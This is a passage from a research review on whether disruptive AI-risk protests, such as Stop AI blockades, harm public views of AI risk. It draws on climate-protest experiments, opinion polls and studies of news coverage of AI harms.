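| Visible grievance | Videos of killings | Lost jobs and homes, bank bailouts | Cold homes, rising bills |
| Short concept | "Systemic racism" | "The 99%" | "Insulation" |
| Others who used it | Universities, centre-left Twitter users | Think tanks, Democratic groups | Businesses, charities |
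| Repetition | Waves of protest over six years | About two months of camps | Weeks of road blockades |

Protest size is the only factor that these studies tested even somewhat directly. Dunivin and colleagues found much larger jumps during major protests than at other times, including times of smaller protests. Ziems and Yang measured size by the number of protesters and found the tiny correlations described above. *Say their names*, the source of the June 2020 estimate, calls those protests the largest in American history, so they are a poor guide to what a hundred people outside an office can achieve. Insulate Britain is a more relevant case for AI campaigners, but the evidence for it is the weakest.

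The studies only partly tested the effect of a visible grievance. Ziems and Yang measured the effect of notorious killings, but Dunivin and colleagues did not include footage in their models, so their remark about it is untested. AI protesters have nothing comparable that they could film, which is a serious handicap if a visible grievance matters as much as it seems to.

The value of a short concept is inferred from comparing different cases, because no study here compared a catchy term with a clumsy one for the same idea. Gottlieb thinks the "99%" helped journalists turn a complicated problem into a story, and HuffPost reported that newspaper articles with the phrase "richest one percent" rose from at most 32 a month to 174 in October 2011. Amenta and Polletta summarise Sidney Tarrow's argument that new terms spread when they fit familiar ideas and other people can easily adapt them. But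 "systemic racism" spread even though it is academic language, while interest in the plainer "housing segregation" did not grow. This offers some reassurance to AI campaigners who worry that "recursive self-improvement" is too clumsy.

Researchers have measured what allies did but not how much difference it made. Gaby and Caren found that movement organisations and think tanks became more influential in the discussion of inequality after Occupy. *How did inequality gain such prominence on the democratic party agenda?* describes how groups in the Democratic coalition took up the message and pressured the party's leaders. In *Attention and counter-framing in the Black Lives Matter movement on Twitter*, centre-left accounts kept to the topic of systemic racism more consistently than activists did, because activists' posts varied more with events. Allies may therefore be better than protesters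 at repeating a message steadily, with the drawback that they choose the message themselves.

The effect of repetition is the hardest to separate from the effects of other features. Later waves of BLM protest generally raised interest in more terms, but the last wave was also the largest and followed the most famous video. Repeating a tactic may even be counterproductive. The University of Bristol's *Insulate Britain* argues that disruption attracts the press particularly when it is new, and contrasts Extinction Rebellion's first occupation of central London with its later protests. A group that blocks the same company's doors every month may need to change almost everything except its message.

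## Does dislike of the protesters spread to the issue?

In experiments on climate protest, people who read about a blockade usually think worse of the protesters but not of their demands. However, in the largest of these experiments, support for climate policies fell too, and earlier experiments on other causes had similar results. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on AI protest, and dislike of protesters may spread more easily to AI risk than to climate change.

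### Five separate opinions

Someone who reads that Stop AI has blocked an office door could form opinions about the blockade, Stop AI, the wider movement (which includes law-abiding groups such as PauseAI), the protesters' proposed ban on RSI, and how serious the danger is. Only the last two concern the issue itself. A question such as "do you support these activists?" mixes several of these opinions, so someone who answers no may object only to the blockade.

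Researchers also need to ask about the ban and the danger separately. A reader might fear RSI but see a ban as something fanatics want. Another might think the fear is silly but favour strict rules for AI companies to protect jobs.

Nearly all the experiments use rating scales, which can show that people have become more negative about an issue, but not that they now think of the protesters when it comes up. A fall in concern about the climate would be good evidence that the protesters' image had attached to the issue. Unchanged concern is weaker evidence that it hadn't, because people could care as much as before and still associate climate change with soup-throwing protesters.

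### Where it spread

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. It defines extreme protest as behaviour that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Extreme protest reduced support for the movement in all six experiments, and support for its central cause in five. People's earlier views made little difference to these effects. For example, conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who held up his supporters' cars, according to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

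Feinberg and colleagues explain the effect by how much people identify with the protesters, or see them as people like themselves. In the last three experiments, they found a chain of reactions in which people judged the protest immoral, felt less emotionally connected to the movement, identified with it less and then supported it less. The researchers randomly assigned which protest people read about but not the reactions that came before the loss of support, so the order of those reactions is partly an assumption. The findings still suggest that protesters can lose support even among people who agree with them.

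The extreme protests varied widely. In one fictional example, animal rights activists drugged a security guard to break into a laboratory, which is far more extreme than sitting in a doorway. In his 2022 article on Just Stop Oil, the psychologist Colin Davis calls the results for the cause "somewhat mixed" and suspects the harm may be limited to protests that involve a threat of violence.

His explanation doesn't work so well for a later experiment in France, described in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*. The researchers preregistered their plan before collecting data from a representative sample of 8,001 people. Participants learned about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, those who learned about the extreme actions were less supportive of the activists,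 less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These differences were larger for more extreme actions.

This is the best evidence that dislike can spread, and it concerns an issue that everyone in France had heard of. The effect was larger for more extreme protests, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But in a sample this large, even a very small fall in support would be statistically significant.

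### Where it stayed with the protesters

In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) tried to separate the effect of a blockade from the other differences between disruptive and lawful protests. In June 2023 they showed 1,698 people in Germany one of three versions of a fictional news report about a climate protest beside the Transport Ministry in Berlin. In the first version, the protesters demonstrated in a park. In the second, they blocked the street next to it, and in the third, a driver also used force against them.

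Average support for the protesters' actions, on a scale from 1 to 11, was 8.0 in the park, 5.9 in the street and 5.6 when the driver intervened. Support for their demands was about the same in all three groups. People's feelings about climate activists in general, Last Generation and Fridays for Future were also about the same, as was their likelihood of voting for each of the main parties.

The participants came from social media and the researchers' own mailing list, and they were more left-wing than the German public. People who already agree with a demand might be hard to put off, but Joly and colleagues found much the same pattern among centre-right voters and regular drivers. More worryingly, 23% of the people who read about the protest in the park later recalled that the protesters had blocked a street. They seem to have already had a fixed idea of climate activists, which one short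 report was unlikely to change, so any damage to the cause could have happened before the experiment began.

Davis varied how protesters were described in reports of the same protest. In his experiments, hostile descriptions reduced support for the protesters but not for their demand, which suggests that people don't judge a demand by the protesters who make it. He reports the same result for nonviolent protests about climate change, racial justice and abortion rights, with British, American and Polish participants. He was still preparing the work for publication in 2022 and gave no figures, so it is impossible to tell how small an effect he could have detected.

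Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by the Australian psychologist Jarren Nylund and colleagues, in which protesters either held a peaceful rally or blockaded a building and spray-painted it. The 178 Australian students in the first experiment and the 511 British adults in the second both thought the disruptive activists more immoral and supported them less. In the second, which asked about the issue in more detail, the disruptive protest also increased concern about climate change and people's intention to do something about it. It made no difference whether the activists targeted a fossil fuel company or a shop. Campaigners who blockade an AI company may therefore get less credit than they expect for choosing a target they blame for the problem.

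Two other teams measured what people did with their money. Mannoni (2026), in *Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore*, randomly assigned 1,004 Italians to read or not read a real news report about activists who had targeted the *Mona Lisa* with soup. More than four in five readers disapproved of the tactic. But readers were as worried about the climate as non-readers, and as likely to give a one-euro bonus to an environmental organisation. Readers who approved of the tactic, or weren't sure, were more willing to join a protest than non-readers. That comparison wasn't randomised, though, and those readers were probably keener on protest to begin with.

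In *Do Words Matter?* (Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma, 2026), 1,907 people in Britain earned up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of digits. They then read a report of a moderate or a radical climate protest, written in neutral or negative language, and chose how much of the money to give to a climate charity. The radical protest scored 42 out of 100 for acceptability and the moderate one 58. Those who read about the radical protest gave 20.9% of their earnings, and those who read about the moderate one gave 22.1%. The difference could easily be due to chance, and even the largest plausible loss to the charity was about 8 pence a person.

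The negative language lowered acceptability by only five points, but people who read it gave 2.6 percentage points less to a charity, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hostile reporting might therefore harm a cause more than a radical tactic does, although neither estimate is precise enough to confirm this. Giving to a charity also differs from supporting a policy.

Disruption can even make people more confident in a movement while they disapprove of its protesters. In *By Any Means Necessary?* (Mclaren and Walker, 2024), Black and white Americans read about a police killing that was followed by no protest, a march or more disruptive actions, up to setting fire to an empty police headquarters. Both groups judged the protesters more harshly the more disruptive they were. But white participants who read about a protest, even a disruptive one, became more confident that Black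 Lives Matter could bring about racial equality. Black participants' views of the movement did not change.

### Real articles and a real campaign

Most of these experiments used invented reports or a single real one. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a British trial that used 100 real articles. The researchers drew them at random from two years of mainstream coverage of disruptive environmental protest, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen. They compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none.

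The share of people who named the environment as one of the country's top problems rose by 13 percentage points, from a base of 13%. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3 points from 47%. The share who agreed with "I see myself as an environmentalist" fell by 5 points from 54%, and concern about climate change did not measurably change. (The post gives these changes as plain percentages, but they make sense only as percentage points.)

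The rise in salience is less impressive than it looks, because participants had just read about the environment. The rise in policy support is uncertain. A simple comparison of groups this size would have a margin of error of about four points, so the result presumably depends on statistical adjustments. But of all the results in these experiments, the fall in environmentalist identity comes closest to showing that the protesters' image had spread beyond them. Vandeweerdt suggests that participants may have meant they were not like *these* environmentalists. If so, the word "environmentalist" had come to suggest the protesters, but support for the policies did not fall.

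Social Change Lab, a research organisation, studied a real campaign by surveying the same 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. It found that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Researchers call this a radical flank effect, in which a radical group makes a moderate one look more reasonable. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to greater support for climate policies, and the trend was slightly negative (p = 0.19). A United Nations climate conference took place at the same time, and the survey put the two groups side by side, so the results are hard to attribute to the blockade alone. The French researchers looked for a radical flank effect and found none.

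### What people say protest does to their views

Opinion polls can make the damage look much worse. In October 2022, a week after the protest at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,031 Americans about activists who blocked traffic or damaged art. Patterson and Mann report in *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests* that 46% said such actions decreased their support for efforts to address climate change, 13% said they increased it, and 40% said they made no difference.

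People are poor judges of what has changed their minds, and they can also use the question to express disapproval of the protesters. Among Republicans, 69% reported a decrease in support, compared with 27% of Democrats, but many of those Republicans may not have supported the cause much in the first place.

Patterson and Mann also ran an experiment within the survey. They asked everyone whether fossil fuel use endangers public health, but randomly put this question before or after the one about protest. If thinking about the protesters put people off the cause, those asked about protest first should have been less likely to agree. They were very slightly less likely to agree, but the difference was not significant.

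The two results differ sharply, but they aren't quite comparable, because the poll asked about support for action and the experiment measured a factual belief. Somebody could accept that fossil fuels are harmful and still be less willing to pay for a solution. Most people in the experiment had also probably heard about the soup already, so the question may only have reminded them of an opinion they formed a week earlier. The experiment is good evidence that a reminder does little, but it can't rule out that the original news did more.

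### Why the results differ

The findings disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. The French team found a fall in support for policies, while Nylund and colleagues found a rise in concern. A dramatic protest could make the same person more frightened of climate change but less willing to support policies, because they don't want to reward the protesters.

Sample size also limits how small a difference an experiment can reliably detect. An experiment with two groups of n₁ and n₂ people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations. The table shows this difference for six experiments, assuming equal groups except in the trial of real articles.

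| Experiment | Compared with | People per group | Detectable difference | Result for the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Control group | 1,600 | 0.10 | Policy support fell |
| Vandeweerdt | No article | 2,573 and 649 | 0.12 | Policy support rose slightly |
| Bechtoldt and colleagues | Moderate protest | 950 | 0.13 | No clear change in donations |
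| Joly and colleagues | Protest in a park | 570 | 0.17 | No change in support for demands |
| Mannoni | No article | 500 | 0.18 | No clear change |
| Nylund and colleagues (Britain) | Peaceful rally | 255 | 0.25 | Concern rose |

The German and Italian experiments would usually have missed a difference as small as 0.10 standard deviations. Most of the "no change" results are therefore compatible with dislike of the protesters spreading slightly to the issue, but they rule out the large backlash that 46% of Americans reported. Sample size can't explain why two of the British experiments found a change in the opposite direction.

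Experiments about real groups may produce different results from experiments about invented ones. By 2025, most British adults had read plenty about Just Stop Oil, so one more article could hardly lower their opinion of it, but it could still remind them of the environment. Mannoni makes a similar point about Italy, where protests at museums were frequent and people may already have adjusted their views. Participants who read about an unknown group form their first opinion of it during the experiment, so any spread of dislike to the issue would show up then.

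The familiarity of the cause may also matter. Nylund suggests that support for climate action is resilient because the issue is widely recognised, and the Stanford article says that extreme protest is unlikely to change opinion on a cause with a long history of moral debate. Both ideas are plausible, but none of these experiments varied only familiarity, and familiarity did not protect climate policies in France.

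Animal rights is a useful comparison because it has less public support than climate action. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that disruptive protests worsened people's attitudes to animals themselves and reduced support for changing how society treats them. This looks like dislike of the protesters spreading to a less established cause. But animal rights protesters also criticise what most of their audience eats, which could make people defensive even if the issue were familiar. The organisation's later research found that the backlash didn't last, and most of the other experiments measured opinions only minutes after people had read something.

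None of this accounts for how many people hear about a protest. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that the original experiments showed everybody a protest, whereas a radical protest would normally reach far more people than a moderate one. But a larger audience helps only if reading about a disruptive protest is better for the cause than reading nothing. Vandeweerdt's results suggest that it is, while the French results suggest that it is worse, in which case a larger audience would do more harm.

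### Would it spread to AI risk?

Dislike of the protesters may spread more to AI risk than to a familiar issue such as climate change, because most people have few associations with AI risk. As a rough model, suppose a person's view of an issue is the average of her associations with it, each scored from −2 (ridiculous) to +2 (serious). Someone has twenty associations with climate change, each scored +1, and then reads about a protester she finds ridiculous, scored −2. Her average falls from 1 to 0.86. If she has only three associations with AI risk, also scored +1, the same protester lowers her average from 1 to 0.25. A sober scientist scored +2 would also raise her average more for AI risk than for climate change, so in this model views of an unfamiliar issue change more easily in either direction.

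People may also find it harder to separate the protesters from the rest of the movement. A Briton who dislikes Just Stop Oil can still support Friends of the Earth, which has been around for decades. Social Change Lab thinks the radical flank effect may work best in large movements, where the difference between radicals and moderates is clear. Few people could explain how Stop AI differs from PauseAI, and the similar names make the two easier to confuse.

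However, AI is no longer unfamiliar. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found limited knowledge of AI but widespread pessimism about it. People who already worry about AI because of their jobs don't depend on protesters for their opinions. Protesters aren't the only source of warnings about catastrophe either, since Anthropic's own share documents contain one. If a cause suffers because people identify less with its movement, those whose worries never came from the movement should be harder to put off.

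This reply is more convincing for AI in general than for AI risk. A reader might still support regulating AI companies after a dozen irritating blockades. But if she first read about the idea that AI systems could build their own successors in a story about those blockades, the idea might seem crackpot to her from then on. Researchers who asked only whether she was worried about AI would miss this.

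Battiston and colleagues also found that AI has not yet strongly divided people along political lines. Mannoni suggests that Italians' views on the climate may have hardened because the issue became so political. Views on AI risk are probably less settled, so if politicians found an insult for AI protesters that worked as well as "eco-zealots", it could affect opinions of AI risk more than "eco-zealots" affected opinions of climate change.

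The tactic also matters. In Feinberg and colleagues' explanation, people first judge the protesters immoral, usually because the protesters have harmed or inconvenienced others. Hunger strikers mainly harm themselves. Joly and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people thought better of a rebel group when told it used hunger strikes or demonstrations than when told nothing about its tactics. Being told about blockades or sit-ins had no significant effect. The study concerned armed political conflicts and opinions of the group, so it is only a hint that hunger strikes outside AI companies carry less risk than blocking their doors.

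The closest experiment on AI tested messages without protesters. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a preregistered trial by Social Change Lab in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Human extinction made people least willing to act, with a score of 14 out of 100. If the message is already hard to accept, unpopular protesters could make it harder still, or there might be little support left to lose. The trial can't show which would happen.

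It would be fairly easy to run an experiment that randomly assigned people to read about an AI blockade, a lawful AI protest or neither. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.10 standard deviations, it would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 4,700 in all. Using an invented protest group is a weakness in research on Just Stop Oil, but it would be realistic here because most people have no opinion of Stop AI yet.

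## Which aspects of AI do the news and the public already dwell on?

Between 2022 and 2024, news about AI's harms focused far more on jobs, disinformation, privacy and bias than on extinction or loss of control. By 2026, most Americans expressed concern about nearly every harm pollsters asked about, including loss of control. But when people had to choose between warnings, they chose those about jobs and children most often and those about extinction least often. Someone who reads about a blockade outside an AI company therefore probably already has other reasons to worry about AI.

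### The harms in the news

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines which harms the news covers, using English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. It covers only national outlets that the website Media Bias Fact Check had rated for political leaning. Paywalls and dead links blocked about three-quarters of these outlets' articles, which left 42,853 from 27 countries.

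The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise the harms in each article. They worked out categories by hand from 1,060 of the summaries, and the model then sorted the rest. GPT-4o found at least one harm in 16,312 articles. The table shows the share of these articles that mentioned each kind of harm. One article could mention several.

| Kind of harm | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
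| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election disinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, biased systems, copyright infringement |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, loss of human contact |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, fake sexual images |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

Economic harms, which are part of the societal category, appeared in about 25% of the articles that mentioned a harm, more than three times as many as mentioned existential risks. About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk, or 2.8% of all the AI articles collected, including those that mentioned no harm.

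These figures are approximate because the model made many mistakes. Allaham and colleagues reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the examples that human coders found. Even in some of these, more than a third of its labels differed from the human ones, although its choice was often plausible too. The difference between 7.2% and 8.3% therefore means little. The researchers also dropped "structure and power" because the model did badly on it. That category may have included some of the coverage of powerful AI companies, so the table is a poor guide to how often the news discussed corporate conduct.

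*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers six countries over the same period, using different categories and a more accurate classification. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles about AI's harms, 37.3% of American ones and 25.1% of Israeli ones. The share covering misuse by malicious actors, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia.

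Safety failures and limitations came up in 20.0% of the American articles. That category covers everything from a chatbot with weak guardrails to the end of humanity, so the figure doesn't show that catastrophe got more attention than the first study found. A reader could learn from such coverage that chatbots can misbehave without learning that AI systems might escape human control.

### Left, right and the opinion pages

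Across the 27 countries, existential risks appeared in 9.1% of articles about harms in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those in left-leaning ones. Environmental harms appeared in 0.7% of such articles in right-leaning outlets and 2.4% in left-leaning ones. Both gave much more space to societal harms and to legal and rights-related harms.

In the United States, outlets on the left and right also wrote about different things within the same category. Allaham and colleagues found that 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets covered discrimination and toxic content, compared with 24.9% from left-leaning outlets. But some right-leaning outlets complained that AI was biased against conservatives, while left-leaning ones described mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour. On safety failures, left-leaning outlets wrote about guardrails that are easy to break, and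 right-leaning ones wrote more about extinction and loss of control. The right-leaning group included only about 460 articles, so a few outlets with strong interests could have produced much of this contrast.

For campaigners, this means that the audience most used to reading about extinction may not be the one most worried about AI. In a September 2026 poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). If people simply absorbed what their preferred outlets stressed, we might expect a smaller gap, or even the opposite one. The two findings aren't closely comparable, because the news data are older and come from many countries, and "risks" in the poll could mean anything from lost jobs to extinction. Still, party loyalty may affect people's level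 of worry more than a two-percentage-point difference in coverage does.

Long-term dangers had a larger share of opinion pieces, at least in Sweden. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) collected opinion pieces about AI from leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found only 74 that were really about AI, which three people classified. In 11 pieces, or 15%, the core argument concerned a long-term risk, defined as a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence. Another 31 concerned short-term risks, and 32 had no core argument about risk.

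Academics wrote eight of the 11 Swedish pieces on long-term risk, and people from industry wrote or co-wrote the other three. Politicians and campaigning organisations wrote none. One professor, a mathematician, was responsible for four. Computer scientists wrote mainly about short-term risks and not at all about long-term ones. Readers who met the idea of an AI catastrophe in these pieces would have associated it with professors, and perhaps with a disagreement between them, well before they associated it with protesters chained to doors.

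Older research can also miss coverage of loss of control because of how it categorises articles. Bruinsma and colleagues describe a study of news from 2010 to 2022 in which 47% of articles centred on AI addressed risks explicitly. The study's categories were cybercrime, disinformation, surveillance and biased data, with none for loss of control.

None of these figures is a safe baseline for a protest in 2026. By October of that year, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press (AP) story, reported that the risk of AI evading human control was "once the stuff of science fiction" but had become a more pressing concern. It added that even leaders of the companies developing the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown. One news story can't show how much attention has shifted overall, but loss of control probably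 gets more of it than in 2024. If so, a rise in public awareness of that risk after a blockade could easily be part of a trend that began without the protesters.

### What people say when pollsters list the harms

The AP and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be "extremely" or "very" important in the government's approach to AI, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Smaller majorities gave those answers for limiting environmental harm and for economic growth. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

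People rated each goal separately and never had to choose between them, so these figures may not mean that loss of control is as prominent in people's minds as jobs. Few people are likely to tell an interviewer that human control of AI doesn't matter much. Some may also have taken control to mean keeping a machine from escaping its makers, and others to mean having a doctor check a computer's diagnosis.

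A different poll that month asked about something closer to the protesters' fear. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. According to the headline, they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which conflicts with the permanent ban sought by groups such as Stop AI.

Questions of this kind measure whether people accept a worry once somebody mentions it, not how salient it is. For example, in May 2026 CBS News (2026) asked a yes-or-no question about several possible aims: "Do you think AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use to...?" 78% said yes to "replace human workers with AI", and the same share said yes to "give themselves more power". But 71% also said yes to scientific and medical advances, and 68% to making tasks easier. At least two-thirds agreed with every item, whether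 or not it was favorable to the companies. The small differences between the items are more informative than any single percentage, and they suggest that people are slightly more willing to suspect the companies than to credit them.

Repeating a question with the same wording also helps, because any bias from the wording should be about the same each time. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 64% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% in April 2025. The share who thought businesses weren't doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI was already high and hardly changed over the same period, rising from 73% to 76%.

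Worry about jobs has grown as well, most of all among young adults. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among people aged 65 and over, the figure rose from 58% to 63%.

People seem to worry more about AI's effect on the country than on themselves. In a Fox News survey of voters that Balara (2026) reported in April, 63% said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation in the United States. Only 30% said it hurts their own lives, and 26% said it helps. Many of those who said AI hurts job creation can't have been describing their own experience, so they had presumably heard about it from other people or the news. Much of the worry about jobs may therefore be as secondhand as the fear of extinction, even though jobs are often treated as a concern that people can see for themselves.

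### What comes to mind without a list

The best evidence for second-level agenda-setting would be answers to an open question, such as what people would tell a friend about AI. The AP interviewed a few people and quoted them, which gives a glimpse of such answers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the motorway around the clock. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, the film in which robots kill people. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, talked about children, teenagers and privacy. Kelly Opp, from New Mexico, was concerned that AI could make people lazy and weaken their personal connections.

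These examples show how much detail a poll percentage leaves out, though three interviewees can't represent a country and reporters choose which remarks to print. Theusch clearly knows the idea that machines might turn on people, and he would probably tell a pollster that it worried him. But his image of it comes from a film, while he pictures unemployment in terms of particular trucks on a particular road. None of the three mentions AI protesters in the published quotations.

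AI as a whole also seemed to be a fairly minor issue for the public in 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). People ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The paper calls this result unprompted, but elsewhere it describes people as ranking AI alongside other issues, which suggests that they were given a list. Either way, the result concerns the first level of agenda-setting, not the second.

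Google searches roughly measure what people think about unprompted. Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide searches for "AI extinction" and "AI suicide" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement on the danger. They stayed low during the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at about the same time, after years close to zero.

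The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Someone who fears a catastrophe might search for "will AI kill us" or the title of a book, whereas "AI suicide" is a natural search for anyone looking for a particular news story. Still, one teenager's death seems to have led more people to search than warnings of human extinction did. Harm to children competes strongly with extinction risk for attention, and reporters can cover it without first explaining how AI systems might improve themselves.

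### Which warnings people choose

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A theme scored above zero if people picked its messages as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

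When people had to choose which warning would move them to act, jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk came last. Ordinary polls don't force this choice, so people can say they are very concerned about everything. According to the same paper, about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, slightly more than the 57% in the five-country survey who were concerned about jobs. People rate the two worries about equally when asked about each separately, even though jobs ranked far above existential risk in the forced choice.

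The small number of messages is a more serious weakness than the number of answers, since each message appeared about 3,500 times. One badly written message can drag down a theme's average. In the mental health theme, a line about AI as a good therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore" pulled the average from about zero to well below it. Better messages about extinction might also have scored higher, although the British trial of March 2026 used its own messages and also found that extinction made people least willing to act.

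The paper also overstates how uniform the result was. Its summary describes existential risk as the worst theme across all demographics, but 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth out of six. This is a small exception, but young people take part in many of the protests.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons for the poor result. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The authors concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to messages about AI. The third reason fits the finding that Texans worried most about crime that felt close to home. An obvious objection to it is that nuclear war frightened people although most had never experienced it. The authors reply that pictures of Hiroshima were familiar and that many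 older people remembered bombed cities. People have no comparable pictures or memories of an AI catastrophe and have seen one only in films.

### Persuasive is not the same as salient

The test measured which messages people thought would persuade them, not which ones they would remember a week later or whether any changed their minds. "AI could kill everyone" may be the least persuasive of the 18 themes and variations and still be the easiest to repeat to a friend. That would be bad for protesters, because readers would remember both the claim and that they hadn't believed it.

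People in the researchers' focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A concern can therefore be highly salient without leading people to demand a law.

A low score against other messages also doesn't mean that a message has no effect, because one of the six themes had to come last even if all of them moved people. And protesters aren't simply looking for the most popular complaint about AI. A group that wants to stop recursive self-improvement might get a warmer response with signs about jobs, but people would then come away thinking about jobs.

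### Warnings from insiders

Company leaders, as well as protesters, warn about catastrophe. When these leaders call for a slowdown, as the AP described, reporters can cover the danger without mentioning arrests or blocked doors. Readers may also take the warning seriously because of the speaker's job, although sceptics may suspect a commercial motive.

The researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was a warning but not a protest, which makes it a useful comparison. A resignation gives journalists different attributes to report, such as what the person worked on, what he knew and why he left. Coders could apply the same categories to coverage of the resignation and of blockades at the same company. If much more of the resignation coverage were about the danger, that would suggest that disruption draws attention away from it. But an insider differs from a protester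 in expertise as well as tactics, and the comparison couldn't separate the effects of the two. If the resignation coverage were mostly about Coxon himself or a quarrel at Anthropic, disruption would be a less convincing explanation for the lack of substance in protest coverage.

### More than two possible answers

A blockade may make people think of a technical danger or of eccentric protesters, but it may also remind them of a concern about AI they already have. Suppose someone with Theusch's concerns hears on the radio that police have arrested AI protesters in San Francisco, and the report doesn't say what the protesters wanted. He may well assume they were there about jobs. He might approve of them, worry more about AI and tell a friend about driverless trucks, without having heard of recursive self-improvement.

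A teacher who hears about the protest might think of her pupils. Somebody who distrusts the AI companies might take the arrests as further evidence that the companies get their way. Where data centres are an election issue, people may connect the protest with the one planned down the road. Ortutay and Sanders noted that data centres had become prominent in major races before the November 2026 elections, although environmental harms had appeared in under 2% of the earlier articles about AI's harms. A data centre is local and visible, and people can oppose it at a public meeting, so it draws attention more easily than a danger inside a computer system.

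In all these cases, the protest would have made AI more salient without changing the attribute people already associated with it. Something similar happened to Occupy Wall Street when coverage of inequality moved on to the minimum wage. Some campaigners would be content with this, because people worried about jobs may still support strict rules for AI companies. But researchers would miss it if they coded people's answers only as "danger" or "protesters". They would need separate categories for jobs, children, data centres and the conduct of companies, and would need to ask people about AI both before and after the protest.

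## What have news reports of AI risk protests stressed?

The emphasis of news reports has depended largely on the protesters' tactic. Most headlines about blockades and occupations have been about arrests, while most about the hunger strike that began in November 2026 named the danger the striker feared. After an alleged threat against OpenAI's staff in November 2025, some writers also began to treat the fear of human extinction as dangerous in itself.

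Nobody seems to have published a systematic content analysis of news coverage of AI risk protests. The closest research concerns AI news in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares the stories that news outlets in different regions tell about AI. It finds that North American outlets tend to tell cautionary tales, and links this to a more negative tone in North American news as a whole. A negative article about Anthropic may therefore reflect the usual tone of the region's news more than the protests outside the company's offices.

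Without a systematic study, individual articles can only illustrate how reporters have covered these events. This section compares 24 articles, 17 about protests in 2026 and seven about the alleged threat or later violence. They are not a representative sample, because San Francisco, technology websites and late November 2026 are heavily overrepresented. The comparison also concentrates on headlines, summaries and opening paragraphs, and an article that opens with arrests may still explain the danger later.

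### One blockade, four reports

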